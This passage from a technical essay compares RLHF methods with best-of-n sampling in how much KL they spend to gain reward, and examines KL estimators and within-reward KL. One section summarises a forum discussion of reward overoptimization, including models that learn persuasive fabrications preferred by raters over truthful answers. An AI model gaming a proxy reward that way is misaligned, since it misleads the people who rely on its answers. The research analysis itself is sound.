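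They tested two tasks, safety and summarization. For safety, they started from Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model without preference training, and used prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. They trained a second Zephyr-7B model on human safety preferences and used it as the reward model. For summarization, they used Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the initial policy and another of the same size as the reward model.

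They tried many settings for PPO and GRPO on each task, 56 runs in all. Every run had a KL penalty, with a coefficient between 0.001 and 0.05 on BeaverTails and between 0.00001 and 0.1 on TL;DR. For best-of-n they went up to n = 10,000 and computed the KL with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues. The table gives each method's largest reward gain within the KL range of the estimated limit, which ends at 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR.

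| Task | Limit | Best-of-n | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| TL;DR | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

The best GRPO runs reached 77% of the maximum on BeaverTails and 73% on TL;DR, and the best PPO runs reached 75% and 55%. The researchers left the two highest PPO runs on TL;DR out of their main plot because the curves were noisy, and the next best gained 0.187, or 48% of the maximum. In the plots, both algorithms lie well below the limit at every KL tested, while best-of-n lies on or near it.

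The highest rewards in the table for best-of-n and for the limit were bound to be close, because a weighted average of 10,000 scores cannot exceed the highest of them, which is what best-of-10,000 returns. The agreement at smaller n is better evidence that best-of-n is near the limit. It fits the calculation for normal rewards, in which best-of-n achieves more than 90% of the possible gain. It also suggests that distributing KL unevenly across prompts adds little reward on these two tasks, since the penalized objective behind the limit has one λ for all prompts and so lets KL vary between them.

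RL's shortfall is too large to be noise. Five GRPO runs on TL;DR with identical listed settings had maximum gains between 0.249 and 0.277, a range much smaller than the gap to 0.387. The missing penalty in the earlier experiment can't be the whole explanation, because all of these runs had a penalty. A stronger penalty seemed to help GRPO on TL;DR. The run with the weakest penalty gained 0.175, and the best result came with a coefficient of 0.07.

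RL might have done better with more training. The plotted points are checkpoints from within runs, so Eisenstein and colleagues' objection to snapshots applies here too.

These results don't reproduce a tenfold gap. The table doesn't list the KL at which each run reached its reward, so we can only make a rough conversion from reward to KL. If the limit grew as √KL over the whole range, 77% of the maximum gain would require 59% of the maximum KL. A GRPO run that reached that gain at the full 9.14 nats would have used about 1.7 times the minimum KL. The same calculation gives 3.3 times for the best PPO run on TL;DR. The true ratios would be higher if the limit leveled off at high KL, as it plausibly does for a safety score once nearly all answers are safe.

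Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured reward with the same model that training maximized, not with a separate gold reward model. Their experiment therefore measures how much proxy reward is gained per nat of KL, which is where most of the gap that Gao and colleagues found arose. It doesn't show which method gives better answers at a given KL. Tilting by the proxy reward is optimal only for the proxy. Compared with tilting by the gold reward, it multiplies each response's probability by an extra factor of exp(error/λ), up to a constant, where the error is how much the proxy overrates the response. These factors grow exponentially as λ falls, so even a policy that reaches its proxy reward with the least possible KL can lose gold reward.

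## Is KL counted the same way for both methods?

Researchers usually calculate best-of-n's KL with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, but estimate a trained policy's KL by averaging the log-ratios of sampled responses. If the formula underestimated KL or the averaging overestimated it, RL could look less efficient than it is.

### The formula for best-of-n is an upper bound

The formula can only err by giving too much. Beirami and colleagues prove this by treating the draw of a response as the draw of a random number between 0 and 1. Line up all responses from lowest to highest reward, and give each an interval as wide as its initial probability. The interval in which the number lands determines the response. Best-of-n then keeps the largest of n such numbers. The largest number u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL of that density from the uniform one is

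∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

But best-of-n returns a response, not a number. Going from the number to the response discards the number's position within its interval. Discarding information can lower a KL divergence but never raise it, so the true KL is at most the value of the formula. The two are nearly equal when every interval is narrow, because the position within an interval then carries almost no information.

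Beirami and colleagues give an example with the widest possible intervals, in which a model has two equally likely responses and one scores higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ.

| n | KL by the formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 |

The true KL can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which is the KL between a policy that always gives the better response and the initial policy. The formula keeps growing with n even after the policy has stopped changing.

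Ties have the same effect as likely responses. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, half of the initial policy's responses pass, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass. The KL is then the same as in the table, even if the model never writes the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two responses tie. Mroueh later proved a similar bound without that assumption, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

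For long, open-ended responses with finely graded scores, the formula's error is tiny. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws give the same response. If that probability is one in a million, the formula for best-of-64 is at most 0.008 nats too high. The probability falls quickly with length. If two responses that have matched so far have a 50% chance of matching at the next token, all 100 tokens of a 100-token response match in about one in 10³⁰ pairs, and the formula is practically exact even for n = 60,000.

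For short factual answers, however, the formula can overestimate the KL. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on four hand-picked prompts. For one of them, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already far too high at n ≈ 20. They propose an estimator that also uses the initial probability of the selected response, which lets it level off as the true KL does. In the two-response example, it gives 0.50 nats at n = 4, closer to the true 0.46 than the formula's 0.64. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests suggest that the estimator's average never falls below the true KL, but Beirami and colleagues have not proved this.

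Correcting the formula lowers the KL calculated for best-of-n without changing the policy or its reward, so best-of-n's curve moves left on a plot of reward against KL. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published best-of-n curves that use the uncorrected formula, including those of Gao and colleagues, conservative. The correction widens the gap with RL very slightly on prompts with long answers, and more on prompts with a few likely answers.

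### From tokens to whole responses

Some researchers report KL for whole responses, and others report it for single tokens. The chain rule for KL connects the two. Write y_t for the token at position t and y_<t for the tokens before it. Since the tokens' probabilities multiply, the log-ratio of a response is a sum:

log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = Σ_t log [π(y_t | y_<t)/π₀(y_t | y_<t)].

Now average both sides over responses from the new policy π. The left side becomes the sequence-level KL. On the right, take one position at a time, and average first over the token y_t while holding the earlier tokens fixed. By definition this gives the KL between the two models' next-token distributions after that beginning. Averaging over beginnings and adding up the positions gives

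KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π [ Σ_t KL(π(· | y_<t) ‖ π₀(· | y_<t)) ].

The marker that ends a response counts as a token here, so changes in when the model stops are part of the sum.

A two-token example illustrates the rule. The initial policy chooses between A and B with equal probability at both positions. The new policy writes A first with probability 0.9. After an A, it writes a second A with probability 0.9, but after a B it still chooses evenly. Each changed choice has a KL of 0.368 nats. The new policy always faces the first changed choice and faces the second 90% of the time, so the total KL is 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.699 nats. Computing the KL directly from the probabilities of the four possible responses gives the same number.

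Token-level and sequence-level KL thus agree exactly, as long as one adds up the tokens. Three common practices break the agreement:

- **Averaging per token.** A policy with a KL of 40 nats over 200 tokens has moved 0.2 nats per token. Next to best-of-64's 3.17 nats for a whole response, 0.2 looks very small, but best-of-64 spread over the same 200 tokens comes to only 0.016.
- **Leaving out unlikely tokens.** To save memory, some training code computes KL only over the policy's k most likely next tokens. Suppose these had a combined probability of 0.99 under the initial policy and now have 0.90, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Their part of the sum is −0.086 nats. The omitted tokens, if they too kept their relative probabilities, contribute 0.230, so the true KL is 0.144. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, correct for this by drawing one of the omitted tokens at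 random and weighting it to stand for the rest.
- **Sampling at another temperature.** Temperature is a setting that makes a model's choices more or less random, and at zero the model always picks its likeliest token. Take a policy that gives A a probability of 0.9, up from 0.5. Its KL is 0.368 nats. At temperature zero every sample is A, so the average log-ratio is 0.588. That isn't the KL of the policy that always answers A either, which is 0.693.

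The widely used k3 estimator no longer estimates either direction of KL when the tokens come from a policy other than the one being scored, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. Zhang and Ba remove the error by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the scored policy to its probability under the policy that produced it.

Averaging KL per token makes RL's KL look smaller, so it can't have created the gap between RL and best-of-n. Changing the sampling temperature can raise or lower the KL estimate, so a careful comparison requires computing KL for the same distribution that the samples came from.

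### Estimating the KL of a trained policy

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so the KL of a trained policy is always an estimate. Code in the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* computes the simplest estimator, called k1, which is the log-ratio for each sampled response. Its expected value is exactly the KL, so it has no bias. A single sample can still be far off, and it is even negative when the policy writes a response that training has made less likely.

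Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described two alternatives that vary less when the policies are close. One, now called k2, is half the square of the log-ratio. The other, k3, adds π₀/π − 1 to the log-ratio and is never negative. The added term averages zero over the new policy's samples, so k3 is unbiased, like k1.

Of the three, only k2 could seriously inflate a measurement. In Section 1's example, the initial policy writes a response one time in a million and the new policy writes it half the time. The KL is 6.2 nats, but k2 averages 43. k2 is much closer for small changes, and it can also be too low. For the shift from 0.5 to 0.9, it gives 0.285 instead of 0.368.

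Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared the k1 and k3 estimators on whole responses. They took a GPT-2 model that writes film reviews, trained it on preference pairs to write positive ones, and drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The table gives the average estimate over all prompts and its standard deviation, by the number of responses per prompt.

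| Estimator | 1 response | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Exact next-token KLs, summed | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The supposedly low-variance k3 did much worse than k1. It uses the ratio π₀/π, which becomes enormous when the trained model occasionally writes a negative review that the initial model would have been far more likely to write. For some prompts, the variance has no upper limit. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical errors in computing the ratio.

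The estimator in the last row applies the chain rule. It samples a response, but at each position it computes the full KL between the two next-token distributions instead of using only the token that was drawn. The only randomness left in the estimate comes from which prefixes the policy samples. The estimate is unbiased and never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is no higher than that of k1.

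These errors are small compared with a tenfold gap. With k1, averaging over a few hundred prompts gave the KL to within about 2%, and k3 was 7% too low, which would make RL look better. An estimator that measures KL correctly can still push training in the wrong direction when used as a penalty, but that affects the policy rather than the measurement. A study that used k2 could overstate RL's KL, but the gap doesn't depend on k2, since it also appears in the *Controlled Decoding* study below, which averaged plain log-ratios.

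### How small changes add up

The chain rule also shows how a trained policy can accumulate a large KL from small changes at each token. A shift of 0.05 nats turns an even choice between two words into roughly 66 to 34. If a policy shifts by that much on average at each of 200 tokens, the total is 10 nats, as much as best-of-60,000.

Best-of-n can't accumulate KL in this way. It returns a response only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the probability of that is at most n times the response's initial probability. The log-ratio of every response is therefore at most log n, however long the response is. Best-of-64 uses about 3.17 nats whether the answer is 200 tokens long or 2,000.

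This difference does not come from how KL is counted. A KL of 10 nats measures how much more likely the trained policy's whole responses have become, and summing over tokens only shows where that change occurred.

In reinforcement learning, longer answers increase the total KL further. At 0.05 nats per token, lengthening an answer from 200 to 300 tokens raises its KL from 10 to 15 nats. Best-of-n may also favour long answers, if the reward does, but its KL stays under log n regardless of length.

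Writing one token at a time doesn't force a policy to use more KL, though. Any distribution over responses can be written as a series of next-token distributions, and for best-of-64 their KLs add up to no more than 3.17 nats. The exponentially tilted policy, which reaches its reward with the least KL possible, can also be written this way. To match it, a trained policy would have to change its next-token choices only as far as they affect the expected reward. Even a slight shift adds KL, including at positions where the choice doesn't affect the reward.

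### Choosing responses, blocks or tokens

An experiment at Google varied how much text a method chooses at a time. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a prefix scorer, a model that reads an unfinished response and predicts the reward it will get if the initial policy completes it. They used the scorer in two ways, without changing the initial policy's weights:

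- **Tokenwise control** multiplies the probability of each possible next token by an exponential function of its predicted reward, then draws a token.
- **Blockwise control** draws K continuations of M tokens each, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and repeats this until the response ends.

Best-of-n, which the paper calls best-of-K, is blockwise control with a block long enough for the whole response. CD-FUDGE trains the scorer to predict the final reward from each prefix of a sampled response. CD-Q trains it to match its prediction at each token to its average prediction one token later, and uses the actual reward only at the end.

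Mudgal and colleagues compared these methods with best-of-K and with three ways of changing the weights. These were PPO with a KL penalty and two direct alignment methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and its variant IPO. For DPO and IPO, the policy wrote pairs of responses during training, which were ranked by reward. The initial policy was PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. They varied the penalty strength and learning rate across training runs to cover a range of KL, and kept to values below 10 nats.

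For the trained policies, they defined KL as the average log-ratio over whole responses. For best-of-K they used the standard formula, and for blockwise control they used an upper bound:

KL ≤ [log K − (K − 1)/K] × E[number of blocks].

This bound follows from the same reasoning as the chain rule. Each block is a small best-of-K with its own KL, and the KLs add up along the response. With K = 6, each block contributes up to 0.96 nats, so the bound for a 128-token response is 0.96 nats with a single block, 3.8 nats with blocks of 32 tokens, and 15 nats with blocks of 8.

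In the first task, the reward was response length, which a program can count exactly, so there was no separate gold reward. Best-of-K produced longer responses than PPO, DPO or IPO at the same KL. RL's disadvantage therefore appears even when the reward is exact, which fits the finding of Gao and colleagues that the methods differ mostly in how much KL they use to reach a given proxy reward. However, length is a hard case for trained policies because each extra token can add KL.

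Choosing in blocks didn't have to use more KL, since blockwise control with CD-Q matched best-of-K's curve. With K = 6, it reached about the same length and KL as best-of-50. This is consistent with the formulas, which give 2.93 nats for best-of-50 and 0.96 nats per block, or about 2.88 nats for three blocks. Tokenwise control also did better than the trained policies on this task.

The second task was to make replies in a conversation more helpful and less harmful. A reward model trained on human preferences guided the methods, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged how often the new replies beat the initial policy's. Best-of-K again had the best curve. Blockwise control came next, well ahead of PPO and IPO, while tokenwise control improved little on the trained policies. Selecting blocks for this reward made the replies longer. On a third task, summarizing Reddit posts, best-of-K beat blockwise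 control, which beat IPO.

Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at the same KL. Choosing a little text at a time may not be inherently inefficient, though, because two other things change with block size. First, the KL bound becomes looser, because several draws of a very short block often produce the same words, just as several draws from a two-response model often produce the same response. Some of the extra KL may therefore be an overestimate. Second, CD-Q has to predict the reward from less text, and it was not very accurate even with complete replies. It picked the reply people preferred in 63% of pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model. On the length task, where CD-Q predicted the reward well, dividing the response into blocks did no visible harm.

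Tokenwise control has another problem that even a perfect scorer would not fix. Reproducing the tilted policy exactly requires weighting each token by the average of exp(reward/λ) over all its completions. Mudgal and colleagues' rule instead exponentiates the average reward, so it gives too little weight to a token that usually leads to mediocre responses but sometimes to excellent ones.

Another experiment applied blockwise control to a model already trained with DPO. With K = 8 and a total KL of about 5 nats, the combination did about as well as blockwise control alone with K = 32. That total is an approximation, obtained by adding 2.5 nats for DPO and 2.5 for the selection. The exact total requires averaging DPO's log-ratio over the selected responses. These are probably the ones whose likelihood DPO had raised by the largest factors, so the true KL is probably somewhat above 5 nats.

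Mudgal and colleagues remark that measuring KL over whole responses favours PPO, DPO and IPO, because these methods directly optimize the trade-off between reward and sequence-level KL, whereas tokenwise control optimizes a next-token version of it. Best-of-K doesn't optimize that trade-off, and the formula for its KL can only overestimate it. PPO still improved less than best-of-K for the same KL on both tasks where the two were compared. Training lasted only half a pass through the data for length and one pass for helpfulness, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

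## Does RL change things that the reward does not ask for?

Errors in how KL is counted don't explain the gap, so RL policies do move further from the initial policy than best-of-n does. Gao and colleagues suggest one possible cause. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without raising the proxy or gold reward. They give this as a reason not to compare methods by KL, but they don't measure how much of RL's KL comes from such changes.

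### Splitting KL by reward

A short derivation makes the idea exact. For a given prompt, let p(r) be the probability that a response from the policy π has proxy reward r, and let π(y | r) be the probability of response y among the responses with that reward. Then π(y) = p(r) · π(y | r), and the same holds for the initial policy, with p₀ and π₀. The log-ratio of any response is therefore a sum:

log [π(y)/π₀(y)] = log [p(r)/p₀(r)] + log [π(y | r)/π₀(y | r)].

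Averaging both sides over responses from π gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(p ‖ p₀) + E_r [ KL(π(· | r) ‖ π₀(· | r)) ],

where the average in the last term is over rewards drawn from p. The first term on the right is the KL between the two distributions of proxy reward. The second is the within-reward KL. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a split of this kind for a model with several good and several bad answers.

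Best-of-n selects responses only by score, so if it breaks ties at random, it multiplies the probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor and has no within-reward KL. Exponential tilting does the same. A trained policy may change these probabilities by different factors. The resulting within-reward KL does not increase the average proxy reward, which depends only on p, so restoring the initial proportions among equally scored responses would lower the KL without changing the reward.

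Tilting has no within-reward KL, so a policy's excess over the minimum KL is its own within-reward KL plus the extra KL from having a reward distribution shaped differently from tilting's. For best-of-64 with normally distributed rewards, the excess is 0.43 nats and comes entirely from the difference in shape.

Reward models give finely graded scores, so two long responses rarely tie. If we group responses by exact score, the within-reward KL is therefore close to zero for every policy. The derivation works for any grouping, so we can use narrow bands of score instead. KL within a band can then raise the average reward by no more than the width of the band.

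### What collapse costs

Within-reward KL can be very large. Suppose the reward is pass or fail and the initial policy gives a good answer 10% of the time. A policy that gives only good answers, in their original proportions, has a KL of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. A policy that always gives one particular good answer, whose initial probability was e⁻³⁰, has a KL of 30 nats. Both get the maximum reward, so the extra 27.7 nats are within-reward KL.

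An ordinary answer can have an initial probability of e⁻³⁰. A response made of 43 even choices between two tokens has about that probability. The policy can also vary its answers and still have a large KL. If it spreads its probability equally over a thousand good answers, each with an initial probability of e⁻³⁰, its KL is still 23 nats, and a person reading a few dozen samples would see few, if any, repeats.

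If the reward is pass-or-fail, the initial policy passes with probability q, and training raises that probability, then the KL between the reward distributions is at most log(1/q). Any KL beyond 2.3 nats is therefore within-reward KL when q is 10%, as is any KL beyond 6.9 nats when q is 0.1%.

For graded rewards, the normal model from Section 3 gives a similar result. Best-of-64 raises the average reward by 2.34 standard deviations. Suppose RL needed 32 nats for the same gain, ten times as much as best-of-64, and that all the trained policy's responses fell into a single band a tenth of a standard deviation wide. About one in 390 of the initial policy's responses falls in that band, so the KL between the reward distributions would be about 6 nats. The remaining 26 nats would be within-reward KL.

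Uneven gains across prompts can't easily explain the 32 nats either. Gaining eight standard deviations on 29% of prompts and nothing on the rest gives the same average reward, but requires only 9.4 nats on average. So if the gap is tenfold and rewards are roughly normal, most of RL's KL is probably within-reward KL.

The smaller gaps that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured don't require this explanation. Their best GRPO run on safety used about 1.7 times the minimum KL, by the rough conversion in Section 3. That would be 4.7 nats for a gain of 2.34 standard deviations, and a policy could use that much just by making its scores more uniform.

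Very simple policies do collapse in this way without a KL penalty. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that when a policy chooses between a few answers, GRPO with small enough steps ends up putting all the probability on one of them. In a toy task from *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) with three correct tokens, GRPO settled on one of them even when all three started out equally likely, and the chance of a correct answer stayed high throughout. Collapsing from three equally likely answers to one adds only log 3 ≈ 1.1 nats of KL, but a language model has far more than three ways to phrase a good answer.

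### Two correlated rewards

Within-reward KL may also change the gold reward. This possibility came up in the AI Alignment Forum discussion under Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from human preferences.

A commenter, davidad, worried that human raters prefer impressive-looking fabrications to admissions of ignorance. In ordinary text, looking well-reasoned is somewhat correlated with being right. He argued that RL pushes the model to break this correlation, whereas filtering finished outputs preserves it. Buck objected that RL with a KL penalty leads to the tilted policy, which shouldn't generally be worse than best-of-n in this respect.

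Erik Jenner then gave a toy example with two positively correlated normal variables. If one draws 1,000 pairs and keeps the pair with the highest first value, its second value will usually be high too. One can instead change the distribution so that a typical draw has an equally high first value. The effect on the second value depends on how one changes the distribution. If only the mean of the first variable moves, the second doesn't rise.

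To put numbers on this, let the first variable be the proxy reward and the second the gold reward, both with a standard deviation of 1 and with correlation ρ. Suppose a policy raises the average proxy reward by δ and the average gold reward by g, and leaves the spreads and the correlation unchanged. Its KL is

KL = δ²/2 + (ρδ − g)² / (2(1 − ρ²)).

The first term is the KL between the distributions of proxy reward. The second is the within-reward KL, which is zero when g = ρδ, the gain in gold reward from tilting by the proxy. If g is zero, the total simplifies to δ²/(2(1 − ρ²)). The table gives results for ρ = 0.8 and δ = 2.

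| Change to the policy | Proxy gain | Gold gain | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt by the proxy reward | 2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Raise both, but gold by less | 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Raise the proxy reward alone | 2 | 0 | 5.6 |

Raising the proxy reward alone takes 3.6 nats more KL divergence than tilting, and the extra divergence comes from lowering the gold reward at every level of proxy reward. The ratio between the two divergences is 1/(1 − ρ²) for any δ. This ratio is 2.8 when ρ is 0.8 and about ten when ρ is 0.95, so a better proxy increases the KL divergence needed to raise the proxy reward without raising the gold reward.

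Jenner said he was unsure what changes RLHF makes. He had suggested earlier that a model might have partly separate mechanisms for producing truth and for producing high ratings, and that training could strengthen only the latter. One tentative reply was that training would strengthen both, the rating mechanism slightly more, and that the result would not clearly differ from filtering. The middle row of the table shows such a case, with KL only 25% above the minimum, so this kind of partial reinforcement would not produce a large gap.

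Sam Marks worked out a different example with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. Their model mixes a component that makes outputs both true and persuasive, one that makes them only true, and one that makes them only persuasive. The components' weights add up to one, and training for persuasiveness can change only these weights. Suppose the weights start out equal and the components' contributions average 1, 1 and 2, in that order, each with a standard deviation of 1. The initial outputs then have an average truth score of 0.67 and an average persuasiveness of 1. Keeping only outputs with a persuasiveness of 2 raises the average truth score to 1.17. Training instead puts all the weight on the component that is only persuasive, which also gives an average persuasiveness of 2 but a truth score of zero.

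Here the model can't represent the tilted policy, so it has to become less truthful to become more persuasive. Paul Christiano pointed out that, with a KL penalty, such a limit on the model is the only way to get this kind of mismatch. He wrote that without a penalty, the outcome depends on the details of gradient descent. Marks himself doubted that the example was very relevant to the overoptimization seen in practice, since the example produces no overoptimization under best-of-n.

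In Gao and colleagues' experiment, RL and best-of-n gain similar amounts of gold reward for the same proxy reward, as Buck noted in the discussion. This counts against the extreme version of Jenner's example, because if RL raised only the proxy reward, it would gain far less gold reward than best-of-n.

RL's extra KL can leave the gold reward unchanged if it comes mostly from changes to features that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward, such as habits of phrasing. Suppose responses have 100 independent, normally distributed features of this kind, and training shifts the mean of each by 0.6 standard deviations. Each shift adds 0.18 nats, so together they add 18 nats to the KL. A policy that would otherwise have a KL of 2 nats would then have a KL of 20 nats, ten times as much, with the same gold reward.

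### Less varied summaries

Models become less varied after RL training, which is consistent with collapse. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had learned from human examples to summarize Reddit posts. They trained it further with PPO and a KL penalty, and separately applied best-of-16 sampling to the starting model, using the same reward model for both.

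Researchers drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of the same post differed. The PPO model's summaries were much less varied than the initial model's, both by a count of distinct word sequences and by a comparison of meanings using a sentence-embedding model. A third measure, which checks whether sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

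The reward may favour one kind of summary, so less variety alone is not evidence of within-reward KL. Best-of-16 is a useful control because it uses the same reward model but has no within-reward KL. Kirk and colleagues report this control only for variety across posts, using one summary of each. PPO reduced this kind of variety too, though by much less than it reduced variety among summaries of the same post. Best-of-16 kept variety across posts at least as high as in the initial model, by the two measures on which PPO's summaries of the same post had become less varied. Using the reward model therefore can't by itself explain why PPO's summaries of different posts became more alike.

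In this task, at least, PPO lost variety without producing better summaries than best-of-16. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred best-of-16's summaries to the reference summaries more often than it preferred PPO's. So although best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats, its greater variety does not seem to come from having improved the summaries less.

There is no best-of-n measurement of the larger loss of variety, the one among summaries of the same post. Best-of-16 can't make any one summary more than 16 times as likely, but it could still favour summaries that say much the same thing in different words. That would count as lost variety on the measures Kirk and colleagues used.

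Their test of the KL penalty fits the idea that training makes unnecessary changes. A stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the initial model, and the optimal policy would normally regain variety as the penalty increases. In the test, a stronger penalty lowered performance as expected, but it also made summaries of the same post even less varied. This suggests that the trained policies were not optimal for the penalized objective.

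The evidence is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Kirk and colleagues saw the same trends in summaries written by OPT, another family of models, but initial tests on models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful differences in variety. They suspect their measures work poorly on long answers. The measures also aren't in nats, so the loss of variety can't be converted into an amount of KL.

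### KL spent late in the response

Another way to look for unnecessary changes is to undo some of them and see how much reward disappears. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, did this with a Llama 3 model trained by DPO, a direct alignment method, and the model it was trained from. They tried two ways of switching between the models while writing a response:

- **By position.** The trained model writes the first t tokens and the initial model writes the rest.
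- **By KL.** The trained model writes a token only if the KL between the two models' next-token distributions exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the initial model writes it.

Both methods gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than the baseline, which blended the two models' distributions in the same proportion at every token. Qi and colleagues compared them on 1,000 instructions over a range of settings, scoring the responses with a separate reward model.

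If we switch from the trained model to the initial model after t tokens, the total KL is what the trained model accumulates over those t tokens. This follows from the chain rule in Section 4, because every later token has the initial model's next-token distribution and adds no KL. Consider again the policy with 0.05 nats at each of 200 tokens, or 10 nats in total. If the first 50 tokens determined the reward, switching after them would reduce the KL by 7.5 nats without lowering the reward.

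In the DPO model, the KL per token fell as the response went on, so switching reduces KL by less than in this example. But the later tokens evidently added less reward per unit of KL than the early ones did.

One reason may be that early tokens reveal most of what the reward measures. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on shortened responses and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with only the first 40% of each response, and 69.9% with only the first quarter. On another dataset, using only the first 40% lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 71.9%.

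The switching experiment shows that part of a trained model's KL is used inefficiently, but not how much. Late tokens may still have added some reward, in which case not all of their KL was within-reward KL. The baseline was a simple blend, not the best possible policy, and Qi and colleagues did not plot best-of-n. DPO also differs from PPO and GRPO, so the pattern may not hold for policy-gradient training.

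### Can within-reward KL be measured?

Some evidence from smaller models comes closer to measuring this directly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so the network could be fully accurate with many different distributions over answers. They compared RL to supervised training on different sets of correct labels, and tested how much each made the network forget another task, recognizing clothes.

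The researchers calculated which fully accurate distribution had the least KL from the initial network. Training on labels drawn from it caused less forgetting than RL did. Forgetting followed KL closely in this experiment regardless of the training method, so RL probably ended up above the minimum KL. For a fully accurate policy, any KL above the minimum is within-reward KL.

RL still did much better than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same when training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to answer science questions. Even without a KL penalty, GRPO reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL than supervised training on outside answers. They also prove that, under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the least KL among those that get full reward. RL may thus use more KL than best-of-n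 for the same reward but less than other ways of training.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures KL among correct answers in a task where a small network picks from a limited number of actions, several of which are correct. It compares training with no penalty, with several standard penalties, and with a new penalty that applies only to changes among correct answers. When the runs were matched at about 96% correct, the new penalty gave a substantially lower KL among correct answers than any other method, including the usual KL penalty.

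As expected, the method that penalizes this quantity had the least of it. The usual penalty left some, which is more informative because the same paper proves that the exact optimum under that penalty has none. Sampling noise can't be the reason, since the researchers calculated the expected reward and the penalties exactly. Either training had not reached the optimum, or a network that shares its weights across inputs could not represent it. The researchers measured KL from the initial network to the trained one, the reverse of the direction used in comparisons with best-of-n, and plotted the values without listing them.

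No published study appears to have estimated within-reward KL for a trained language model. With a pass-or-fail reward, it would take little more than the data that researchers already collect:

1. Estimate the total KL on each prompt.
2. Estimate the pass rates of the initial and the trained policy on the same prompt.
3. Calculate the KL between the two pass-or-fail distributions and subtract it from the total.

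If training raised the pass rate on a prompt from 10% to 90%, for example, the KL between the pass-or-fail distributions would be 1.76 nats. If the total KL were 20 nats, the other 18.2 would be within-reward KL. The subtraction has to come before averaging over prompts, because pooled pass rates hide differences between prompts and would make the within-reward KL look too large. For a graded reward, score bands would replace pass and fail.

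## Does gradient training take a costly path?

Policies trained with RL seem to change the proportions of equally rewarded responses, which adds within-reward KL without increasing reward. The objective does not favor this change, so the cause may be the path that training takes. Gradient ascent could have a systematic bias that would change the proportions even if every gradient were exact. In practice, training also estimates each gradient from a limited number of sampled responses, and random errors in those estimates could change the proportions too. These two causes would make KL grow differently during training.

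### A bias without any noise

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with initial probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The first is wrong and has a reward of 0. The other two are right and have a reward of 1, so the average reward starts at 0.1. Exponential tilting raises the average to 0.9 with the smallest possible KL divergence from the initial policy, 1.76 nats. It multiplies the probabilities of both right responses by nine, which keeps the split between them at 70:30. The new probabilities are 0.10, 0.63 and 0.27.

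We can also raise the average reward by gradient ascent. Each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. We compute the gradient exactly, with no sampling, and take very small steps. When the average reward reaches 0.9, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.83 and 0.07. The split between the right responses is now about 92:8, and the KL is 1.89 nats.

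The more likely response gains faster because the gradient for a response's logit is the response's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a more general form of this formula. At the start, both right responses have an advantage of 0.9, so multiplying by their probabilities gives gradients of 0.063 and 0.027, and the first logit rises more than twice as fast. When training uses samples, this happens because the policy writes the more likely response more often, so training reinforces it more often.

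The imbalance then feeds itself. If π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two right responses and V is the average reward, then

rate of change of log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

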